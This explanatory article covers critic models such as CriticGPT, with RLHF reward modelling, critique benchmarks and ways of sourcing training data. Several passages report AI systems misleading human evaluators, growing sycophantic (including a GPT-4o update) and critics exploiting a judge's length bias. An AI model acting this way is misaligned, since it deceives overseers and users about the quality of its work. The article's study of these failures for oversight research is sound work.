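# Critic models: language models trained to find flaws in the outputs of other models

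## What is a critic model, and why train one?

A critic model is a language model trained to read a question and an answer and to write a text that points out what is wrong with the answer. Researchers call that text a critique. It usually consists of a few comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the answer. OpenAI built its early critics to help labelers, the people whom AI companies pay to rate, compare or correct what their models produce. The best known of these critics is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2024 from a GPT‑4 model to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. (Reinforcement learning has an older use of the word "critic", for a component that estimates future reward and writes nothing. That is a different thing.)

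OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the post that introduced CriticGPT, gives the example of a task to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but allows no access to files outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution converts the path to an absolute path, uses Python's startswith() function to test whether it begins with "/safedir", and raises an error if it doesn't. CriticGPT found a flaw that is easy to miss on a quick read. It quoted the line that contains the test and called the method insecure: "Users could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly."

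Both attacks work. The startswith() method compares characters, so a file at "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" passes the test even though "/safedir_old" is a different directory. A symlink, or symbolic link, is a file system entry that points to another location. The function ChatGPT used to build the absolute path does not follow such links, so an attacker who can place a link inside "/safedir" to a private folder can use a path that passes the test but leads to a private file.

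CriticGPT's comment ends by suggesting os.path.commonpath() or a more robust method. That function compares whole directory names, which closes the first hole. But it does not follow links either, so the second hole remains until the programmer resolves the links with a separate call. A labeler who checked only that the code used the suggested function would still approve unsafe code.

People often confuse critics with other kinds of model that also take in a question and an answer. They differ in what they output. The last column below gives invented outputs for the "/safedir" solution.

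| Model | Output | For the "/safedir" solution |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | A text that names specific flaws | "startswith() also accepts directories with similar names" |
| Discriminator | Yes or no: does the answer contain a flaw? | Yes |
| Reward model | A number that predicts how highly people would rate the answer | −0.7 |
| Judge | A verdict that settles something, such as which answer wins | Reject |

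*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) defines the critic's task as Q, A → C, where the critic takes a question and answer and writes a critique, and the discriminator's task as Q, A → {Yes, No}. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026), a survey of language feedback, orders training methods by how much of a written judgment they keep, from the whole critique to a single number. Losing the written critique matters to labelers because they can check the claim about similar names in a Python prompt, but they can't check a score of −0.7.

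### How a language model becomes an assistant

The reason for training critics comes from how developers turn a language model into an assistant. The first stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on the role of labelers, notes that this stage gives a model impressive capacities but does not align it to human goals. All later training is called post-training.

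Post-training commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning: people supply questions together with good answers, and the model trains to reproduce answers of that kind. After that comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Labelers look at several answers to the same question and mark which is better. Ideally a person would rate every answer the model gives during training, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, lists the trouble with that: human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent. So developers fit a reward model to a limited number of human comparisons and let it stand in for the labelers. For a question x, a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′, the reward model r trains to make this quantity small:

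$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, the reward model predicts that a labeler will choose each answer 50% of the time. If one answer is 2 points ahead, the predicted chance that the labeler will choose it is 88%. The assistant is then trained to produce answers with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

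### What happens to an error that nobody notices

That formula has no term for truth. The reward model learns only from labelers' choices, so an error they overlook doesn't lower an answer's score. Worse, the error may come with something labelers like. A file-access function that relies on startswith() is shorter and easier to read than one that handles links properly, and a hurried labeler could well prefer it.

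Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what training does with such a preference. Their subject is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any property that an answer can have or lack. Suppose a fraction p of the starting model's answers have the property, and that these answers get a higher average reward than the rest by a margin d. Under weak training pressure β, the fraction grows by about

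$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,d$$

With p = 0.2, d = 0.5 and β = 0.5, training raises the share of answers containing an insecure check from 20% to about 24%. If labelers reliably caught the flaw, d would be negative and training would make the flaw rarer. If the model almost never makes the mistake (p near zero), training has almost nothing to amplify.

Isolated slips by labelers do less harm than shared blind spots. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had to flip between a sixth and a third of human preference labels at random, depending on the model, to halve the margin by which the reward model separated preferred from rejected answers. When Wu instead flipped the 30% that were the closest calls, the signal nearly vanished. In a separate experiment, 50 participants picked the better of two AI responses. On some trials, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it,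 and they failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant went on to praise as "specific and accurate" a response that called Lucifer a planet. This experiment measures how loosely people hold their ratings rather than whether they can spot a bug, but it does not suggest that they read closely.

For direct evidence that RLHF teaches models to get errors past people, researchers usually cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, and gave people 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, people approved the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong programs that evaluators judged correct rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model had learned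 to write wrong programs that passed all the tests the evaluators ran.

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll have since examined the code and challenged this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They found that the training script had cut the stories so short that in roughly 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and that the reward model never received the story. Under those conditions the model could hardly improve except by sounding convincing. When they restored the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the problem disappeared. However, they re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. On the programming task they found milder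 truncation and no decisive fault.

The original authors replied in the second version of the same critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said that truncation is common in practice, and that they had deliberately kept the story from the reward model to imitate labelers who have no time to check a long text. The paper had not mentioned this. If we accept the reply, the experiment shows what happens when the source of reward cannot tell what is true, which is the problem critics are supposed to fix. It is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF.

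Fluri, Chandna and Carroll do not dispute the general danger, and they point out that production systems trained on user feedback have already shown it. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT‑4o made the model so sycophantic that it answered a user who felt like both a god and a prophet with "That's incredibly powerful". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites this exchange as a case of misalignment.

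Newer evidence, without the faults that spoiled the earlier experiment, comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) replaced the human-derived reward with the verdicts of a judge, a weaker language model that stayed fixed throughout. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The judge read each solution eight times, and the share of favorable verdicts became the reward. As training went on, the reward rose, but accuracy fell after an early peak and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. When a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up after its peak. The critic raised peak accuracy only modestly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%.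 The overseer here was a model, and a tired, hurried person may fail in other ways. But the experiment shows the whole sequence, from an overseer's missed errors to a worse model.

### Is checking easier than finding?

The case for critics depends on the assumption that, as Saunders and colleagues put it, "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs." If that holds, a person can supervise a critic on work they could not review alone.

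One of their test problems shows the reasoning. The model receives a long logical formula made of many clauses and must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. A reviewer would normally check a proposed solution clause by clause, but if a critique names a broken clause, the reviewer needs to check only that one to see that the solution fails. The "/safedir" case is similar. To find the flaw unaided, a labeler has to think of directories with similar names, but once a critique points it out, the labeler can confirm it by creating "/safedir_old", putting a file in it, and calling the function to see that the file opens.

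Checking a critique covers only the flaws it names. If it lists two problems, a labeler can check both in minutes, but ruling out a third is about as hard as reviewing the answer from scratch. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), the CriticGPT paper, makes this point. It adds that labelers may struggle to validate an obscure claim, and that a complex bug can spread over many lines of a program and be hard to localize or explain. CriticGPT's comment about startswith() is easy to check partly because the flaw is in one line.

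Kenton and colleagues ran into a simpler failure in early runs, when they set no limit on the length of critiques. The critiques grew longer, and the critic began winning on almost every problem, probably including many where the solution was correct. The judge was biased toward long texts, and the critic learned to exploit this through training. Checking the criticisms should have been the easy part, but the judge could not do it. Caps of up to 150 words restored the balance, though they sometimes left the critic too little room to explain its criticisms. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to fool their judges by default unless designers restrict the players. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people also approved flawed answers because they were assertive or long.

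### From the 2018 proposals to CriticGPT

Saunders and colleagues trace the idea of using AI to help people evaluate AI to three proposals from 2018. In iterated amplification, a person works with copies of a model on questions too hard for either alone, and the next model trains on the results. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In recursive reward modeling, people train helper models on tasks they can evaluate, then use the helpers to evaluate harder tasks, and so on. The wider research program that grew around these ideas is called scalable oversight. For some years it was mostly theory, since no model wrote well enough to help much.

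Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI built the simplest version in 2022 by fine-tuning models on critiques that labelers had written. The critiques were of summaries that each covered one aspect of a passage. In one example, the critique was that the summary set a story in a medieval kingdom when it took place in a video game (the king was called Minecraft Steve). Labelers who could see the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers who couldn't.

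In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues introduced CriticGPT, a critic meant to help labelers. The team included Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2022 paper, which they call their closest predecessor. They moved from summaries to code that ChatGPT had written for real requests, used much larger models, and trained the critic with RLHF on labelers' ratings of critiques. OpenAI announced at the time that it was beginning to use such critics in its own labeling work.

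McAleese and colleagues did not directly test whether a critic's help with labeling leads to a better assistant, because it would have cost too much to train one assistant on labels made with a critic and another on labels made without one. They assumed that contractors who catch more bugs produce data that makes a better assistant, but noted that this could be false if a critic removes some of the labelers' biases and adds consistent ones of its own.

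## How can you tell a good critique from a bad one?

McAleese and colleagues begin their account of how they evaluated CriticGPT by comparing two critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other makes only two minor criticisms, both correct. It isn't obvious which critique is better, because the false claim in the first may mislead a labeler, but the second misses the serious bug.

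In one sample from the appendix by McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT reviewed a pair of Python functions that encrypt and decrypt a message. The encryption routine returns the scrambled message with a short tag, which lets the recipient check that nobody altered the message. The programmer's code discarded the tag, and CriticGPT flagged this, which is a real security hole. CriticGPT also flagged the name under which the code imported its encryption library, saying that another name was preferred. McAleese and colleagues write that at least one of the comments is a false alarm, but not which one. The comment about the name is more likely to be wrong, since the library installs itself under exactly the name the programmer used.

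### Six ratings from 1 to 7

McAleese and colleagues dealt with the puzzle by splitting it up. Labelers answered six questions about every critique and then wrote a short rationale.

| Attribute | A rating of 1 means | A rating of 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Critique-bug inclusion: does the critique point out one particular known bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
| Comprehensiveness: did it miss any clear and severe problem? | Problems missing | All problems mentioned |
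| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem (a false alarm)? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it overall, relative to the others? | The worst | The best |

The known bug in the first row is one that somebody described in advance, either the person who planted it in the code or a labeler who had earlier caught ChatGPT making the mistake. Saunders and colleagues had used a similar measure earlier, in which people wrote deliberately misleading summaries, recorded the flaw they intended, and later checked whether other labelers had found it. To rate critique-bug inclusion, a labeler checks whether the critique identifies the known bug. Comprehensiveness is harder to rate because the labeler has to know what else is wrong with the program.

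If the discarded tag is the known bug, the encryption critique would score near 7 both for including it and for containing a fake problem. A critique made of two true quibbles would score 1 on both and 7 for nitpicks. These scores show how the critiques differ, but not which is better. Labelers judged that only in the last row, where they had just general advice to favor critiques that are accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks. Nobody told them how to weigh a serious bug against quibbles, and McAleese and colleagues say they don't know what balance would be best for training.

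The ratings for nitpicks and fake problems record only whether a critique contains at least one, so a critique with one false claim gets the same rating as a critique with five. This counts against long critiques. If one comment in ten is a false alarm, a critique with two comments has a 19% chance of containing at least one, and a critique with eight has a 57% chance, though the comments are equally reliable.

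### From ratings to Elo scores

Labelers saw four critiques of the same answer side by side and didn't know who or what had written each. People rate more consistently within such a group than across separate tasks, where one labeler's 5 may be another's 3. So McAleese and colleagues kept only the order of the ratings within each group. A critique rated 2 for comprehensiveness beats one rated 1, just as a critique rated 7 would. Each group of four produces six pairs.

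To summarize thousands of such pairs they used Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Each critic gets a number R, and the chance that a labeler prefers a critique by critic A to one by critic B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A computer searches for the scores that best fit the observed preferences, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. If critic A is 100 points ahead, its win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%.

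The formula can also convert a win rate into an Elo lead. On code with natural errors, labelers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 91 points. On code with inserted bugs, model-written critiques won more than 80% of the time, a lead of over 240 points. The human critics came from the same pool of labelers both times, but the bugs differed. A labeler had already caught each of the natural errors once, which favors human reviewers, whereas the inserted bugs were harder for people to spot. An Elo lead therefore depends on the test set as well as on the critic. It also shows only relative quality, because the best of four poor critiques still wins all its comparisons.

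### How often labelers agree

Scores based on human ratings are only as reliable as the ratings, so McAleese and colleagues measured how often two labelers agreed. Labelers agreed most on whether a critique identified a particular bug (critique-bug inclusion), and less on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, particularly for low-rated code taken directly from ChatGPT's training data. They agreed much more often when the code contained an inserted bug and they had a description of it.

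Saunders and colleagues had put a number on this in 2022. Two labelers comparing the same critiques agreed about 75% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%. Here is one way to read that figure. Suppose that one of the two critiques really is better and that each labeler independently picks it with probability q. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.75,$$

which gives q ≈ 0.85. Each labeler would be wrong on about one comparison in seven. If labelers share the same blind spots, they will agree more often than this without being right more often.

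Agreement on critiques was no higher than agreement on the answers themselves. This may not count against the assumption that checking a critique is easier than checking an answer, because the labelers were choosing the more helpful of two critiques, not checking whether a claim was true. That choice can require weighing quibbles against serious bugs, and careful people can differ on how to do that. Agreement was high on known bugs, which fits the assumption better, but in that case the labelers already knew the answer. Saunders and colleagues raise a deeper worry, that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor answer.

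### A right verdict for a wrong reason

Labelers are slow and expensive, so most public benchmarks for critics use questions with known answers. The critic writes its critique and ends with a verdict, "correct" or "wrong", and a program checks whether the verdict is right. The models tested in these papers came out by early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so their scores are now useful mainly for understanding the scoring methods.

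Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*, collected about 3,800 answers that language models had given to questions from 15 datasets, covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, code and simple algorithmic tasks. (An earlier and separate benchmark, from *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023), has the same name.) They measured verdicts with the F1 score, which combines precision P, here the share of rejected answers that really are wrong, with recall R, the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects:

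$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With worked examples in the prompt, GPT‑4 scored 86.0 out of 100 and GPT‑3.5 scored 59.9. Auto-J and UltraCM, two much smaller models trained specifically to critique, scored 65.3 and 61.1. Random guessing scores 50.8, so all four appear to have some skill.

Random guessing is too low a baseline, however. In CriticBench, 51.6% of the answers are wrong, so a program that prints "wrong" every time would have a precision of 51.6% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 score of 68. Both specialized critics score lower than that, and among the models that saw worked examples, only GPT‑4 scores higher. Verdicts also shifted with the wording of the prompt. Vicuna-13b, a small open model, rejected 22% of the answers when asked for only a verdict and under 5% when asked to analyze them first.

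Even a critic with a high F1 score may be giving bad reasons, because the scoring program doesn't check the critique's reasoning. In one problem from *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Dennis and Edward each take 48 minutes to mow a lawn and Shawn takes 24. How many lawns can they mow together in two hours? The solution under review calculates that Dennis and Edward would each mow 2.5 lawns and Shawn 5, but it rounds each 2.5 down to 2, on the grounds that half-mown lawns don't count, and gets 9. The right answer is 10, because the men work together and the two half lawns make a whole one.

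A critic might write, "Wrong. In step 3, 120 divided by 48 is 2.4, not 2.5." If the solution is in fact wrong, the critic gets full credit for its verdict, even though its reason is false. A labeler who checks the division will find that 2.5 was correct and may well conclude that the solution is fine, so this critique could help people less than no critique at all.

Tang and colleagues measured how often critiques reach the right verdict with a bad analysis. They had the open model Qwen2.5‑72B critique solutions to 100 mathematics problems from CriticBench, and asked graduate students in science and engineering to judge the critiques. The verdict was right for 81.3% of the critiques. But 26.0% of all critiques had a right verdict and a bad analysis, either because they missed the real error in a wrong solution or because they claimed an error in a correct one. The sample is small, and the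 true share could easily be 20% or 33%. In this sample, about a third of the critiques that would get credit for their verdict had a bad analysis. The study also counted 14.6% of critiques as high-quality despite a wrong verdict, but this figure is less reliable. The grading rules marked a critique with a wrong verdict as poor only if its analysis contradicted the verdict, so a critique that consistently approved a wrong solution could pass.

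Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) provide a second estimate, from code, in *FindTheFlaws*. They had GPT‑4 write arguments for and against 648 solutions to programming problems, and paid programmers to look for faults in the arguments. In 323 cases, about half, the programmers found problems in the argument for the correct verdict. This probably overstates how often an ordinary critic makes such errors. GPT‑4 had missed the bug in every buggy program in the set when asked to look for it, so its arguments against those programs came from prompts that told it there was a bug to explain.

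### Locating the error

An obvious remedy is to require the critic to say where the error is. Checking its answer takes a dataset in which someone has already marked the errors, and Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* for this purpose. It consists of five datasets, covering medicine, mathematics and science, law, code, and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar. In the science questions, each flawed solution is written in numbered steps, and the dataset records the step where the first error occurs. GPT‑4 drafted these solutions, and experts, most with doctorates in the relevant subject, rewrote many of them so that the errors would fool a non-specialist.

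Checking the step number is still a coarse test. The imaginary critic of the lawn problem would pass because it named step 3, where the solution rounds down. Catching the problem with its critique requires comparing its explanation with an expert's, which is why some of the datasets also include written comments on what is wrong.

Experts also disagree about which passages are flawed. Two doctors independently reviewed each sentence of GPT-written arguments about surgery questions. At least one objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598 of these (56%). In a separate set of medical exam questions, chosen because GPT‑4 got most of them wrong, the clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, and for 97 of the 319 questions neither of the two chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues flagged those 97 questions as unreliable and left them out of their results.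 This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes some of the disputed cases where a person would most want a critic's help.

Recchia and colleagues tested five models, including GPT‑4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that their abilities varied widely. Human experts still outperformed the best model on some tasks. The researchers think the weaker models could also be useful as stand-ins for a human judge who knows less than the system under review.

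### Grading by another model

Comparing explanations by hand again requires human labor, so researchers often give the job to a language model. McAleese and colleagues used GPT‑4 in place of labelers when they screened some versions of their critic. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how far such a grader can be trusted. The benchmark covers nine tasks, from translation and summarization to mathematics and code, and four skills: criticizing an answer, correcting it, comparing two answers, and judging another critique. GPT‑4 grades each written critique from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference critique, which human experts have checked and revised and which counts as an 8.

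GPT‑4's grades of critiques are much closer to those of human experts when it has a reference critique. Lan and colleagues measured the agreement by rank correlation, on a scale where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT‑4 scored 66 with the reference and 47 without it, while the human experts averaged 79. Labelers were also more consistent when they had a description of the bug. People and models both seem much better at checking whether a critique identifies a known flaw than at judging a critique without a reference.

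On this scale GPT‑4 scored 7.8 for its critiques of single answers, the open model InternLM2‑20B scored 6.0, and GPT‑3.5 scored 5.2. The average across all the models was 4.9 on language and chat tasks but 3.2 on mathematics and code. The most common fault was to miss errors or leave out useful suggestions. Critics also did worse on high-quality answers, where nearly half of the errors were subtle, compared with 9% in low-quality answers.

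GPT‑4 ranked first, but a version of GPT‑4 also wrote the first draft of the reference critiques, and GPT‑4 graded the entries. The experts' revisions and the correlation with human grades reduce the risk of bias, but a critique that resembles GPT‑4's own work may still have an advantage.

The same training can also affect a critic's graded critiques and its verdicts differently. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) reports on a small critic that reached an F1 score of 75.7 on CriticBench, which tests verdicts. This was close to GPT‑4's 78.8 when reasoning without worked examples. The last stage of training, reinforcement learning, added 6.3 points on CriticEval, which grades critiques, but only half a point on CriticBench.

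### Letting the correction decide

Tang and colleagues proposed judging a critique by the correction it leads to. In RealCritic, the model reads a solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution. A program checks only whether the final answer is right, and developers can use the same signal to train a critic. Earlier, Lan and colleagues found some support for this idea. They gave InternLM2‑20B critiques of differing quality and asked it to revise answers in mathematics and code. It solved 7% of the problems with critiques from a weak model, 10% with its own critiques, and 50% with human-revised reference critiques. The jump to 50% may partly reflect leaked answers, because the model that drafted the reference critiques had seen the correct solutions.

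RealCritic contains 2,093 solutions to mathematics and science questions, half of them correct, so a model that changes nothing scores 50%. The table gives the average percentage of correct final answers across eight sets of questions.

| Model | Solving the problem from scratch | Correcting another model's solution | Correcting its own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 65.6 | 62.6 |
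| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5‑72B‑Math | 67.6 | 58.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5‑72B | 64.0 | 57.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 55.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT‑4o | 58.6 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

Tang and colleagues stress that all six models beat the 50% baseline when they corrected another model's work. But on a tougher comparison, four of the six did no better than when they ignored the given solution and solved the problem themselves, and the two Qwen models did much worse. When the models reviewed their own solutions, five of the six lost accuracy, often because they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Only o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, gained from reviewing its own work. Its biggest gains came on two sets of questions where its first attempts had been far worse than the other models', so some of the improvement may be due to its low starting point.

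The first column also points to a way of cheating. A model can write a vague critique, solve the problem afresh and present the result as a correction. Tang and colleagues worded their prompt to prevent this, and human experts found that 98 of 100 critiques followed the required procedure. In those 98, the correction was written after the critique and addressed it, but the check can't show whether the model found the error by reading the solution or by working out the answer without writing it down and comparing the two. This may not matter to a labeler, as long as the explanation is true.

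A correction can succeed even when the critique is false. In the lawn example, a critic might write, "Step 3 is wrong, because Shawn mows 6 lawns, not 5." Shawn does mow 5, but 2 + 2 + 6 is 10, so the final answer is right and the critique gets full marks for a false claim. Such coincidences are probably rare in mathematics with open-ended answers. They are more likely in multiple-choice questions, which make up three of RealCritic's eight sets, because a model that abandons a wrong option has only a few left to choose from.

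Scoring by correction also requires a program that can check whether an answer is right, and real requests to an assistant seldom come with one. McAleese and colleagues wanted a method that would work for such long, open-ended tasks. Partly for this reason, they paid people to plant bugs, so that they would know each bug's location and description.

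## Where does the training data come from?

To train a critic, developers need flawed answers and critiques that correctly describe the flaws. Language models produce many flawed answers, but good critiques are scarcer because someone must first work out which answers are flawed and why. Labelers who could do that reliably would have little need for a critic. Developers have tried to get around this by paying people to search for flaws, planting flaws in known places, collecting complaints from internet forums, and asking a stronger model to write the critiques.

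### Paying people to find flaws

The most direct way to get critiques is to have people write them, as Saunders and colleagues did in 2022. Their labelers read more than 2,000 passages, mostly short stories, Wikipedia articles and news. They wrote over 6,000 questions, each asking for a summary of one aspect of a passage, and wrote the summaries too. The researchers trained a model on these, showed labelers the model's own summaries, and asked for critiques. They then trained the model on the critiques as well and had it write 8 to 16 of its own for each summary, and labelers marked the helpful ones. Because the researchers collected the data in rounds, most of the critiques were about mistakes that a model had actually made.

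Each critique had to name a single problem, and the instructions ruled out vague complaints such as "This answer could be better". Labelers graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as bad as the one before. This produced 15,277 critiques of summaries for training.

The model also learned from 31,279 labels to say whether an answer had any flaw. An answer counted as sound if the one person who labeled it wrote no critique, and labelers had to write one for any answer they rated below 7. Labelers found more flaws when they could see a model's critiques, so some of the answers labeled sound were probably flawed, and the model learned from them to overlook errors that people miss.

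Code takes longer to review than a summary. The contractors who wrote critiques for McAleese and colleagues reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. At that pace, 15,277 critiques would take about 12,700 hours. Some contractors still lacked knowledge they needed for a task, such as how a particular Python library works.

### Planting bugs

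McAleese and colleagues built most of CriticGPT's training data the way Saunders and colleagues had made their misleading summaries, by having people put in the flaws on purpose. They call this tampering:

1. A labeler takes code that ChatGPT wrote and edits in a subtle bug.
2. The labeler describes the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. The labeler runs an existing critic on the edited code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
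4. The same labeler rates four critiques of the edited code: three by models, and a "gold critique" made from their own description.

Suppose a corrected version of the "/safedir" function uses os.path.realpath(), which follows symbolic links. A labeler could replace it with os.path.abspath(), which doesn't. The code would still run and look much the same, but the labeler would know exactly what was wrong and could describe the bug in a sentence.

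The check in step 3 is a weak filter. If the critic catches a bug with probability c on each independent try, the bug passes the check with probability

$$1-c^3$$

A bug that the critic catches half the time passes the check 87.5% of the time, and one that it catches 90% of the time still passes 27% of the time. The check therefore removes only bugs that the critic almost never misses. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce it strictly, but they found that it still made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also replaced the critic twice during the project, so labelers had to get many of the bugs past ChatGPT and many others past an early CriticGPT. Judging by their published totals and average lengths, about 7,300 answers in the training set came with a human description of a bug.

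They could have simply collected ratings of critiques of ChatGPT's unedited code, but they give four reasons against it. Style affects labelers' preferences, so they may favor a well-written critique that finds nothing wrong. Labelers may be unable to check an obscure claim. They may also miss a serious problem that none of the critiques mentions. And many unedited answers have no severe bug, so comparing critiques of them gives the critic little practice at finding one.

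A labeler who knows about a bug can immediately see which critiques found it, however well the others are written. Knowing the bug doesn't help the labeler judge obscure claims about the rest of the program. Adding bugs to code that ChatGPT wrote also keeps the surrounding program similar to what the critic will later review, unlike using an existing collection of bugs in human code.

Labelers tended to rate their own descriptions, which serve as the gold critiques, higher than independent raters did. But they occasionally admitted that a model had written a better critique.

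To test whether planting bugs was worthwhile, McAleese and colleagues trained some critics only on comparisons of critiques of unedited code. These critics did much worse both on planted bugs and on natural errors, where they should have had an advantage. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned from a noisier signal, because labelers agree less when they have no known bug to refer to. However, GPT‑4 did the scoring, with no human evaluation to confirm it, and a larger computing budget might have narrowed the gap.

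### Do planted bugs resemble real ones?

McAleese and colleagues concede that planted bugs are quite different from the natural errors in ChatGPT's code. The planted bugs were harder for people to spot and more severe on average. This is partly because the researchers tested only natural errors that a labeler had already caught. Natural errors that everyone overlooked are in neither test set, so the comparison can't show how closely planted bugs resemble the errors people most need help finding.

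This difference led the basic version of CriticGPT, which lacked the search step later added to lengthen critiques, to leave out many types of error that labelers rarely planted. This was probably because a comment on such an error seldom matched the known bug, so it earned little credit and might look like a nitpick or a false alarm.

Still, much of the skill carried over to code with natural errors. CriticGPT caught more of the bugs and made fewer spurious claims than a version of ChatGPT that McAleese and colleagues had trained in a similar way, but on ordinary ChatGPT data.

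The researchers also checked whether labelers' edits left traces that people wouldn't notice, such as a variable named in a different style, because a critic could learn to spot these without understanding bugs. They trained models to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models struggled and larger ones did steadily better, which suggests that there was no simple giveaway.

McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to plant the bugs, hoping the results would look more like an assistant's own mistakes. For *Tricky²* (2026), GPT‑5 and a smaller open model each planted bugs from a fixed list of types in programs that already contained human errors. The researchers acknowledge that models' accidental errors would be more realistic, but they judged that collecting these at scale was not feasible, partly because it is often unclear where a piece of code came from.

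Planted bugs can also be unrealistic. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark of faulty machine-learning code, used a language model to rate the realism of 364 planted bugs from 1 (overt sabotage) to 5 (a plausible oversight). The average was 3.4. One of the more believable bugs switches a neural network into training mode once, before the training loop starts, instead of at the start of each pass through the data. As a result, some of the network's internal statistics stay frozen for 44 of the 45 passes. A programmer could easily make that mistake. But 21 bugs got the lowest rating, and a critic trained on bugs like those would learn to find mistakes that hardly anyone makes.

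In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) told coding agents to add a feature to an existing program and collected the cases in which the agent accidentally broke one of the program's tests, rather than planting bugs deliberately. These bugs looked more like the ones in human edits, and training on 1,200 of them produced bug-fixing models that performed 2% better than models trained on 3,000 bugs from other datasets. These models repair code rather than write critiques, but the method could also supply bugs for training critics, if someone or something then explains the bugs.

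Realistic errors may not be enough by themselves. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on about 100,000 deliberately wrong steps to teach them to notice and fix their own errors. On multiplication problems, the artificial errors covered nearly all the errors the models made naturally, but the models still did not learn to correct themselves. Fixing your own mistake in the middle of a calculation is different from reviewing a finished answer, so this doesn't show that critics would fail in the same way, but it does show that a good match between planted and natural errors doesn't guarantee success.

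### Forum replies and paid notes

Some training data comes from internet forums, where people criticize each other's answers for free. In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) at Meta used threads from Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to train a small critic. They treated the post as the question, a comment on it as the answer, and a reply to that comment as the critique.

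Many replies to an answer are jokes or further questions, and some that do criticize the answer are wrong. Wang and colleagues kept replies that contained phrases such as "beg to differ" or that came before the writer edited the answer. A reply that claimed an error also needed more votes than the answer.

One of their training examples shows what still got through. Someone asked when the browser Internet Explorer would support rounded corners, and the answer was that version 8 wouldn't and that nobody had announced plans beyond that. A reply to that answer began "You are obviously wrong, because IE9 is supposed to support CSS3 too" and ended with a plea for someone to kill the browser. The point about version 9 is useful, but the answer may well have been accurate when it was written, and the plea doesn't help a labeler. Votes are also a poor test of truth, since they depend on how popular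 a reply is and when people read it.

Wang and colleagues also bought critiques from a vendor at $8 each and kept 1,317 after cleaning. The vendor's expert reviewers were native English speakers with strong writing skills and at least a high-school degree. In one example, a recipe for homemade clay calls for "baking power". The reviewer points out that the writer probably meant baking powder, and that the recipe needs baking soda instead. Wang and colleagues found the forum replies more varied and informative than the paid critiques, but adding them to the training data still improved the critic.

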